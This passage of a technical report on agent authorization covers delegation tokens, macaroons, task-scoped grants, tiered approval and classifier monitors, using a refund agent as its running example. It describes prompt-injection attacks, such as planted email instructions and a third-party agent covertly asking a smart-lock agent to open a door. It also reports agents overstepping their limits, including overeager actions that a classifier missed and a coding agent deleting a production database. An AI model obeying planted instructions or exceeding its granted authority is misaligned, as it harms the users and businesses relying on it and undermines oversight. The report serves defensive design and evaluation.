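2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the exchange.
3. The server issues a new token, which `refund_agent` presents to the payment service.

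The new token can record who is acting for whom:

```
"sub": "staff@shop.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "refund_agent",
  "act": { "sub": "manager" }
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the staff member whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the `act` field nested inside it identifies the previous agent. An optional `may_act` field can specify in advance who may act for the staff member.

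This record would help the shop trace a bad refund, but the server decides whether to include it. The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token identifies only the staff member and the payment service can't tell that an agent is involved. Nested `act` fields exist to record the original chain, so *AIP* (2026) goes too far in saying that token exchange keeps no record of it. However, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft for a standard, points out that the different kinds of token still have no consistent way to represent these relationships.

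Even a complete record of the agents in a chain doesn't limit what they can do. RFC 8693 makes earlier actors "informational only", so the payment service must not consider them when deciding whether to allow a call. It couldn't reject a refund on the grounds that the request began with an agent that reads strangers' emails. The exchange also doesn't link the two tokens, so if staff cancel the first, the second may keep working until it expires, unless the company has added its own way to pass on the cancellation. Short lifetimes reduce this risk, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute.

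Scopes also leave out the details that matter most for a refund. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scope can permit transfers but can't specify "$100 to Bob". RFC 9396, a standard introduced after scopes, lets an authorization include such values, but every call then needs its own authorization. That may be acceptable for one refund but would be tedious for a task with twenty steps.

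### Macaroons and other capability tokens

A capability token contains the permission itself, so a service can decide from the token whether to allow a call. Macaroons, a type of capability token dating from 2014, let their holder narrow the permission without going back to the server. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes them as a chain of restrictions, called caveats, protected by the cryptographic function HMAC. HMAC turns a secret key and some text into a short signature that is practically impossible to reverse.

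For a refund, the payment service would create the first signature with its secret key K, and each holder could add a caveat:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token ID)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 1182")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ $60")

The manager passes on the token ID, the two caveats and s₂. The payment service has K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the signatures match. `refund_agent` can add a third caveat in the same way, but to remove the $60 limit it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂.

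A service that verifies an ordinary macaroon needs the secret key or has to ask a service that has it. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Biscuit tokens can also include rules written in a small logic language. *AIP* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed tokens based on macaroons for delegation between agents.

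A plain macaroon works for anyone who has a copy. If `refund_agent` leaked its token, a thief could use it within the same limits. Companies can prevent this by binding the token to one agent's cryptographic identity, but then they also have to protect that identity.

### What tokens miss when the task is in plain language

A person or a model has to turn a request such as "sort out order 1182" into permissions by choosing the amount, the records and the expiry, because neither token exchange nor macaroons can do this. If a model makes that choice from an email, an attacker can influence it. A condition such as "only if the customer has been reasonable" is also hard to write as a caveat, because the payment service cannot check it.

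Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which each service works out the expected call from the user's own task. For example, a user might ask to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase's model translates the request into a formula, and Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but stops one of $101 to ask the user, whereas a general spending cap of $500 would allow both.

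PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its tests and blocked all 634 altered or unwanted calls. But it depends on the task being unambiguous, the user checking it carefully, and each service having a model that translates it correctly. The shop's staff may simply ask the agent to handle today's emails, while the precise request comes from a customer who has no authority to approve a refund. The shop would do better to build each grant from its order records.

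### How well the systems work

The systems in the table all check permissions outside the model. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning fixed security rules that the agents can't change. The broker, Dantuluri and Sundi's own test system, sits between agents and tools. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions.

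| System | Attacks tested | Successful without it | Successful with it | Effect on legitimate tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | 45 workflows run by Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 9 | All 45 completed | 1–2 µs |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Success fell by 7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | Correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% without it, on another benchmark | 3–6 ms |
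| Broker | Four scripted attacks | 4 | 0 | Not reported | 2.6 µs |

The checks add little delay compared with the seconds a model usually takes to choose a call, so speed is no reason to leave them out. The attack rates aren't comparable because the tests and the models differ.

All nine leaks in DelegateGuard's test came from a code review workflow whose legitimate output was a public comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any permission check that ignores a message's content will treat a harmless comment and a secret the same way if the agent, purpose and destination match. A grant for `send_email` has the same weakness, so the shop still has to limit which records the session can read. In a related test, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks but also stopped 80% of the legitimate tasks.

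A simple list of allowed destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard in that test. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after someone had cancelled its task or sent the wrong data through a permitted tool. The list allowed all ten, but DelegateGuard blocked them.

DelegateGuard's protection also depends on the quality of the grants it receives. When the researchers added one external destination to the grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

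SEAgent labels every tool and agent by properties such as sensitivity and trustworthiness, then tracks how information moves between them. It doesn't create a grant for each task. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, even through a trusted agent. In the demonstration, a third-party search agent secretly asks a smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the call because the request began with the third-party agent.

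That case study is SEAgent's only test against a confused deputy. The researchers also ran its software on multi-agent travel and mortgage tasks, but without labels or rules, so nobody knows how often the rules would block legitimate delegation. At the shop, they might block all legitimate delegation. Another SEAgent rule stops untrusted outside text from leading to a sensitive change, and almost every refund begins with a customer's email. The shop would need an exception for refunds, and it would be reasonable to apply it only when the grant is narrow.

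### What agent frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi looked for eight protections in three popular frameworks for building agents and in MCP's authorization rules:

| Protection | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Record of who delegated the task | No | Partly, but not from agent to agent |
| Narrower permissions at each handover | No | No |
| Tokens that work only for their holder | No | Partly |
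| Short-lived tokens | No | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly |
| Cancellation that reaches every service | No | Partly |
| Tamper-evident log | No | No |
| Permission checks outside the model | No | Partly |

Developers using these frameworks can add the missing protections, and none of the three is presented as a security system. But a company shouldn't assume that a sub-agent's role description limits its permissions.

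The evidence differs between columns and within them. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. Their results apply to the versions current in mid-2026. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. They cite a separate audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

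In a test on a simulated company, a broker reduced the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could reach from 8,100 to an average of 1.5. The 8,100 figure reflects the size of the company, since the sub-agent had access to everything without the broker. The 1.5 figure is more useful because it depends on the task and would stay about the same if the company added another thousand tools. The test used no live model, so it doesn't show whether agents could still finish their work.

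### Checks at handover and return

A grant of authority doesn't show whether the manager should have delegated the task. Anthropic's Claude Code checks this in auto mode when an agent starts a sub-agent. Its classifier can block the delegation at that point, while it still has the context showing that the agent, not the user, chose the task.

The shop could do part of this check in ordinary code. Before `refund_agent` starts, the runtime can require an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, and confirm that the order belongs to the customer in this session. A model could then compare the task with the customer's email, but it shouldn't be able to expand the authority granted to `refund_agent`.

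Auto mode checks again when the sub-agent finishes, because a sub-agent given a harmless task can still do harm if it reads a planted instruction while working. The classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the result but still passes it on.

That warning protects the manager from a bad result, but it comes too late to stop a refund. The shop's runtime should also compare the sub-agent's report with the payment log before anyone tells the customer about a refund. If `refund_agent` reports paying $60 and the log shows no payment, the runtime can send the case to staff. Any free text in the report is still untrusted, even when the amounts match.

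A classifier also misses some dangerous actions. Auto mode's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. These figures cover all kinds of action, with no separate rate for handovers.

### Limits on depth, calls and spending

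A depth limit stops long chains of delegation, but it can still allow a large number of agents. If each agent can start *k* others and the depth limit is *d*, one manager can lead to

k + k² + … + kᵈ

sub-agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao allow a depth of three in their example. With five sub-agents per agent, that would be 5 + 25 + 125, or 155. The shop needs only two handovers, from the manager to `refund_agent` and then to `notice_agent`, and it can limit each agent to one sub-agent.

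A manager and its sub-agents need a shared spending limit. The attenuation rule compares each new grant only with the one it came from, so a manager with a $60 limit could give three sub-agents $60 each, allowing them to spend $180 in total. To prevent this, the runtime should subtract each sub-agent's limit from the manager's when it creates the grant, and return any unspent money when the grant expires. After giving one sub-agent $60, the manager would have nothing left to give the other two.

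The number of calls should be limited in the same way. If the manager has ten calls left and gives six to a sub-agent, it should keep four. A retry after a timeout shouldn't count as a second refund if it uses the same idempotency key. Otherwise, retrying after a lost reply could use up the grant and leave the case unfinished.

A system can also stop an agent after repeated refusals. Auto mode pauses for a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no person is available. AgentCap instead gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% of its current value with each refusal. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second refusal, when the score is 0.39, and loses all its permissions after the third, when the score is 0.27. This stops an attacker who keeps probing, but it could also shut down an honest agent whose grant was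 too narrow.

### When a task needs more than its grant

The main objection to task grants is that nobody can predict exactly what an agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that summarizes problems in a repository. This requires only read access, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

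Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well models predict, from a task description, which permissions an agent needs. On 100 invented office tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in 11% of cases and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. A smaller model trained to predict permissions withheld too much in 21% and granted too much in 23%. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set in advance for company use, under any setting tested.

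Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets may each be enough for the task while each allows something the other doesn't, so someone has to decide which set is less dangerous to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds this for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office software.

Imperfect grants can still remove much of the risk. Noyan weighted each permission by how dangerous it was and compared the total with that of an agent given every permission. Limits based on a department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the trained model's prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes permissions the agent needed, so part of the reduction left tasks unfinished.

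Another approach is to start with narrow access and widen it by rules written in advance. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts with access to one source file and its test. When the agent asks for a second file that the task's rules list as available on request, the runtime grants access, then removes it once the tests pass. The runtime refuses requests for files outside the rules, whatever reason the agent gives. In the paper's experiments, the system rejected all ten attempts to use access after it should have ended, while a version that never withdrew access allowed all ten.

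The shop could use this approach for unusual orders. `refund_agent` might start with permission only to look up the delivery and get permission to pay once the courier's record shows a loss. Someone still has to write the rules, and cases they didn't foresee have to go to staff.

Narrow grants make some tasks fail, but how many depends partly on how a company writes the grants. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model wrote a policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attacks, agents completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap accepted any payment recipient that appeared in trusted information about the task.

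Agents sometimes recover from a refusal. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the share that continued safely after one ranged from 54% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of credential. But "safely" included doing nothing more, so these agents didn't necessarily finish the task. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effect on performance and cost also varied by model. A company should therefore test its grants with the model it plans to use, and count both the attacks and the legitimate calls that the grants block.

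The extra work that wrong refusals create for the shop depends mostly on whether a model or ordinary code writes the grants. As an illustration, suppose the shop handles 8,000 refunds a month. If a model withheld a necessary permission on 11% of them, staff would have 880 extra cases, which would take about 29 hours at two minutes each. If ordinary code filled in the order number, price and card, and 1% of cases still needed something else, the extra work would take under three hours.

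The shop can also be stricter about more dangerous permissions. Noyan's recommended settings required the trained model to be 80% confident before granting the most dangerous permissions, but only 40% for the least dangerous. The shop could likewise include a lookup of the customer's own order in every grant, but add `issue_refund` only when its records support a refund.

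## Attaching controls to each tier and measuring them

A tier protects people only once the runtime attaches a control to it. The shop also has to measure whether each control stops bad calls without blocking too many good ones.

### Five levels of control

The lightest control is to run the call at once, and the heaviest is to keep the tool away from the agent.

| Control | What the runtime does | Shop's tier | Example |
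|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Runs the call | 1 | `search_orders` for order 1182 |
| Run and log | Runs the call and records it for staff to review | 2 | `update_address` for a parcel leaving next week |
| Check automatically | Has code or a second model test the call first | 3 | `issue_refund` for $60 |
| Ask a person | Holds the call until someone approves it | 4 | `issue_refund` for $5,000 |
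| Withhold the tool | Hides the tool and refuses any call to it | Any | A tool that deletes orders |

The shop should log tier 1 calls too, because staff will need the record after an accident. In tier 2, someone also reads the log regularly, for example by checking 50 address changes a week.

In tier 3, ordinary code can do most of the checking. For a refund, it can confirm that the order belongs to the customer, that the amount is no more than the price, and that the courier's record shows a loss. Calls that fail a check, or that no check can settle, go to a person. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the shop's 7,960 monthly refunds in tier 3 fail. With the 40 refunds in tier 4, staff would review about 200 cases a month, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. Reviewing all 8,000 would take 400 hours.

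A runtime's decision can depend on the order in which it applies its rules. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that allows each call, denies it or asks a person. It first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions, and in read-only mode it also refuses every change. It then applies the restrictions for the current task, the company's rules and the mode's defaults, in that order. The first matching rule decides, so a broad permission from the company can't override a restriction on the task.

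If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person only when the tool's definition requires confirmation, and otherwise runs the call. A tool whose developer forgot that setting could therefore run without confirmation. The shop should change this default so that Agentao asks whenever no rule matches.

### Which excess to cut first

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of ten risks for LLM applications. It divides the problem into three parts:

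- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has a tool, or a tool has a feature, that the work doesn't require. An example is a `search_orders` tool that can also delete orders.
- **Excessive permissions:** the account behind a tool can do more than the tool needs. The account behind `search_orders` might have permission to change records, for instance.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent can take a high-impact action without an independent check or approval, such as a $5,000 refund.

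The shop should usually cut functionality first, then permissions, then autonomy. Removing an unnecessary feature takes some work once and adds no work to later calls. It also works whether the agent is mistaken, overeager or following a planted instruction. Narrower permissions have the same advantages, but someone has to maintain them as the work changes. Less autonomy means more checks, and each check takes time and can fail.

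In the PocketOS accident, a coding agent deleted a production database while working in a test environment. A token limited to the test environment would have made the deletion impossible, whereas a confirmation prompt would have prevented it only if the person reading the prompt had recognized the danger.

Some tools cannot be reduced any further. The shop needs an agent that can pay refunds, so it has to rely partly on limits to autonomy for `issue_refund`.

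### Claude Code's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode applies such tiers in a widely used product. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions as follows:

| Tier | Actions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; anything that the user's own narrow rules allow | Run |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Run, since developers can review the edits through version control |
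| 3 | Shell commands, web fetches, external tools, starting a sub-agent, file operations outside the project | A classifier checks the action first |

Starting a sub-agent belongs in the top tier even though doing so changes no files. This matches the argument that an agent tool should be ranked by the most dangerous thing it can cause. The sub-agent's own actions then go through the same three tiers, as well as the checks at handover and return.

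Anthropic puts all file reading in its lowest tier, whereas the shop's table would put a bulk read of customer data in tier 3. Claude Code can do this because it concentrates its checks on the later step that would send the data out. Web fetches are in the top tier because they can be that step. This approach depends on the classifier recognizing the later step.

That classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic measured what each stage contributes:

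| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For an agent that takes 1,000 ordinary actions a day, the second stage reduces false alarms from 85 to four, but it misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

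A company can choose a different balance for different actions. It could use both stages for most calls, but send any irreversible action that the strict first stage flags straight to a person. If the agent took ten irreversible actions a day and the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, that would add about one unnecessary question a day.

A person normally gets involved only when the agent asks for approval after a block, or when repeated blocks return Claude Code to manual approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asked for them. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Companies can add their own rules of this kind. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes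 changes to production systems themselves.

### Codex and other approval designs

OpenAI's Codex offers a similar range of controls. In its Auto-review mode, an automatic reviewer handles approvals, while Full Access removes most restrictions. When Codex asks the user, it distinguishes approval of one action from broader permission for the session or longer (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs' July 2026 test of prompt injections also compared Codex's modes. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access and 5.83% in Auto-review, so the automatic reviewer was associated with a drop of about two-thirds. Attacks on Claude's recent models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection Claude Code's classifier adds.

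The comparison between companies has several weaknesses. Anthropic paid for the test, both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, and neither used the protections in its own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The difference between Codex's two modes is more useful for choosing controls than the ranking of the products.

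Many smaller applications have no approval step. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that connect models to MCP tools. They looked for logs, lists that let the user turn tools on or off, and a step that blocks each call until the user approves it.

| Controls in the application | Share |
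|---|---|
| Logs | 90.8% |
| Lists of enabled tools | 77.2% |
| A blocking approval step | 37.2% |
| All three | 32.3% |
| Logs and a list, but no approval step | 40.0% |
| Neither a list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

These figures overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. The designs also vary within each row. The application 5ire lets the user allow a tool once, always or never. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs, and NextChat runs the tool and only records the call.

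A language model classified most of the applications, and a manual check of 30 found that 96.5% of its labels were correct. Majeed and colleagues studied source code, so they could not see how many users turn off an approval step. Their sample also leaves out commercial products. But a company that adopts an open-source application shouldn't assume it will require approval before acting, since 62.8% of those in the sample would not.

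Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, and others don't ask when the agent works in a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) judged that only screening by risk could combine few prompts with high security, but found no product that used it. Claude Code's auto mode, which launched two months before the paper, comes close to screening by risk.

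### What people catch when an agent asks

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. If 3% of commands were dangerous and users rejected exactly those, they would still approve 97%.

To see whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The vendor also gave the same commands to auto mode.

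| | Commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing at least 50 prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same.

The two checks also overlapped almost completely. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A company that adds a quick human approval after an automatic check should not expect the approval to catch much of what the check missed.

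Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result. The design also leaves several questions open:

- The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not hurt them. Developers might take more care with their own company's database.
- Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The study therefore can't show how well people review when an agent asks only about serious actions.
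- Testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, the fall from 17% to 5% isn't necessarily due to fatigue.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. Automatic checks do worse when the danger lies in what the user wanted, as with the overeager actions that auto mode missed 17% of the time.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each.

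Independent evidence also suggests that many people approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

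Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). The share was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and this gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, but people seem more likely to understate carelessness than to invent it.

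### What an approval prompt should show

Part of the problem is that many approval prompts give the user too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most prompts in products show only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

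People seem to review agents better when they have something concrete to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four types of action without checking them, including destructive commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

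For a large refund, the shop could show staff this prompt: "Refund $5,000 on order 1182. The customer paid $60. Staff can't cancel this after payment." The $60 figure comes from the order record, so the agent can't alter it. Staff would probably notice the mismatch sooner with this prompt than with a line of code that contained only the order number and the refund amount.

### A day of 1,000 calls

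Suppose the shop's web developer uses a coding agent that makes 1,000 calls in a day: 920 reads, 70 reversible writes and ten irreversible actions. If each approval takes ten seconds, the developer would spend two hours and 47 minutes a day approving every call, or less than two minutes approving only the irreversible actions.

To compare what each option would catch, assume that 1% of the irreversible actions are wrong. Over 100 working days, that makes ten wrong actions out of 1,000. Also assume that the developer catches 17% of them during the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. With 1,000 prompts a day, only one wrong action in 20 would fall among the first 50, so the average catch rate is

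0.05 × 17% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.6%

The table adds auto mode's results from the same study. All the figures are illustrative.

| Control | Prompts a day | Wrong irreversible actions caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approves every call | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| The developer approves the ten irreversible actions | 10 | 1.7 |
| An automatic check covers the ten | 0 | 8.9 |
| An automatic check, then the developer | Up to 10 | 9.0 |

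Asking about ten calls instead of 1,000 triples the number of mistakes caught and saves nearly all the time spent on approvals. But more than eight of the ten wrong actions still get through, so fewer prompts alone would not make the agent safe. The developer would do better to spend some of the saved time reviewing the ten calls more carefully. Five minutes on each would take 50 minutes a day, less than a third of the time needed to approve everything.

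Applying the 17% from Anthropic's study to this case is an inference. It was measured on testers near the start of a long series of prompts, and people who see ten a day and know that each one is serious might catch far more. Anthropic also did not publish how the rate changed between the start of a session and the fiftieth prompt, so the sharp drop at 50 is a simplification.

Two other studies suggest caution about how much fewer prompts would help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated agent under one of three arrangements:

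| Who decided | Prompts for 18 actions | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | About 40% | 66.8% |

People who answered fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreach they saw. The last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. One possible explanation is that people who have set rules already feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Its 18 actions were also too few to show much about the fatigue of a full day.

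The other study, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The ranking of the approval policies depended on the assumed strength of this fatigue, so the simulation can't establish the best number of prompts.

The other 990 calls would run without a prompt. If 1% of the 70 writes were wrong and each error cost $1 to fix, the loss would be 70 cents a day, while approving all 70 would take about 12 minutes. Reads of bulk or private data would still belong in a higher tier, and the restrictions on sessions that have read untrusted content would still apply.

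### Tests of gating by tier

A runtime can also use risk ratings to decide which tools the agent sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, present a system called risk-aware causal gating. At each step, it shows the agent only the tools that lead towards the goal. A tool with a medium or high risk rating must also meet two conditions:

- required facts ⊆ known facts;
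- authorization facts ⊆ known facts.

For example, if a user asks the agent to answer an email, the sending tool stays hidden from the agent until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the tool stays hidden throughout.

The researchers tested this with 100 invented tools. In 80 tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before anyone had authorized it. The researchers also planted instructions to use such tools.

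| Tools the agent could see | Injected high-risk calls that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose requirements were met | 75% | 100% |
| The next useful ones, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| The same, with risk-aware gating | 0% | 100% |

The agent in this test was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction it could. The result was the same with seven real language models, falling from 25% to 0%. The gating increased their average token use by about 17%, because they sometimes needed an extra step to get authorization.

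The system can still lose tasks if its operator sets it badly. It chooses the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A high-risk tool adds 4 to the total risk, a medium-risk one adds 1 and a low-risk one adds nothing. The operator chooses λ, the penalty for risk. Suppose one route takes a single high-risk step and another takes three low-risk steps. Their scores are 1 + 4λ and 3, so the system selects the safer route when λ is above 0.5.

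When λ was 0.5 in the experiment, no attack succeeded, but half the tasks that needed authorization failed. The system kept choosing a short route through a dangerous tool and then hid the tool because nobody had authorized it. When λ was 1 or more, it completed every task.

Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the risk ratings and the attacks themselves, so the 25% and 0% figures are not estimates for a real company. The protection disappears if untrusted content can supply the authorization, so the shop must never treat a customer's email as proof that staff approved a refund.

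Gating by reversibility alone has had mixed results. *POLAR* tests a system that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. The system scores each step of the undo from 0 to 1 and blocks the call if the lowest score is under 0.8. Six models tried customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with and without the system.

The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose for four of the six models on the airline tasks but fell for five of the six on the shop tasks. With GPT-OSS-120B, the shop score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, the system most often blocked the tools for returning and exchanging delivered goods, and customers often have good reason to request a return or exchange.

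The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the system prevented. In another test on airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change improved the score about as much as the full system. The benefit may therefore have come from making a weak agent do less rather than from judging reversibility well.

The shop should use reversibility to decide how closely to check a call, and block the call only if it fails the check. A rule that blocked every irreversible action would also stop the shop from paying most refunds. Making an action easier to undo, for example by delaying a refund, can reduce the need to check or block it.

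*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes giving an agent a permission only if its department may have it, the current task needs it, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending external email. Noyan wrote a policy for an invented company and had a language model generate 600 tasks and label the permissions each one needed.

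In a reviewed sample of 60 tasks, the labels wrongly granted 0.2% of permissions and wrongly withheld 4.4%. The paper doesn't test the limits on a working agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks they would stop or how many tasks would fail. Noyan's later test of predicted permissions found much higher error rates.

### Measuring a control

A control can fail by letting a bad call through or by stopping a good one, and the shop has to measure both. A record of approvals isn't enough, because it doesn't show which decisions were right.

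The shop can estimate how many bad calls its staff catch by planting false requests, as Anthropic's vendor did. For example, it could add one refund with an obvious mismatch to the approval queue each week and see whether anyone rejects it. Approving it must have no effect, and staff should know that such tests happen. If staff caught all 20 planted requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, since the chance of catching 20 in a row would then be about 5% (0.86²⁰). The shop can test its automatic checks on many more examples, because fatigue doesn't affect them.

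To measure how many legitimate calls a new rule would block, the shop can first run it without enforcing it, which Noyan calls observe-only mode. The runtime records each call that the rule would have blocked, and staff can examine a sample. If most of those calls were legitimate, staff should correct the rule before enforcing it. The old controls have to stay in place during the trial, because the new rule isn't blocking anything yet.

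The shop should also track how many cases the agent completes and how much staff time each control takes. Otherwise, a control that blocks half the refunds might look like a success because it also blocks the bad ones.

These controls work only if someone reads the logs. Most of the MCP applications keep logs, but only 41 of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

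### Signs of a wrong tier

If staff approve nearly every request in a tier, the calls may be too harmless to need approval, or staff may have stopped reading the requests. Planting requests that staff should reject helps to show which. If staff catch the planted requests and the real ones are almost all fine, the shop can move the routine calls to an automatic check. If staff miss them, the approval step offers little protection, and the shop should improve the prompts, ask less often or cut what the tool can do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a runtime shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

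When people write broad standing exceptions to a control, it probably interrupts them too often. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The calls that people exempt most often are good candidates for a lower tier, but each exception should cover a specific harmless action. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broadest rules for the same reason.

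A tier may be too strict if it often blocks legitimate work. When Noyan first compared the generated tasks with the invented company's limits, 46 required a permission that the department didn't have. All 46 were plausible, and most exposed gaps in the limits. Finance staff, for instance, needed access to a system for tracking work. After Noyan revised the limits and the policy, only three such cases remained. A blocked task isn't always a reason to grant more access, though. In two situations, it was right to keep the limit and state the approved way to do the work.

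Harm from a call in the lowest tier is the most serious sign, because the shop has no other control there to stop the next harmful call. After such an incident, the shop should move the tool to tier 4 until someone finds which property the rating missed, then check every other tool in tier 1 for the same property. If `search_orders` changed a record, for example, the developer might have built the shop's other search tools the same way.
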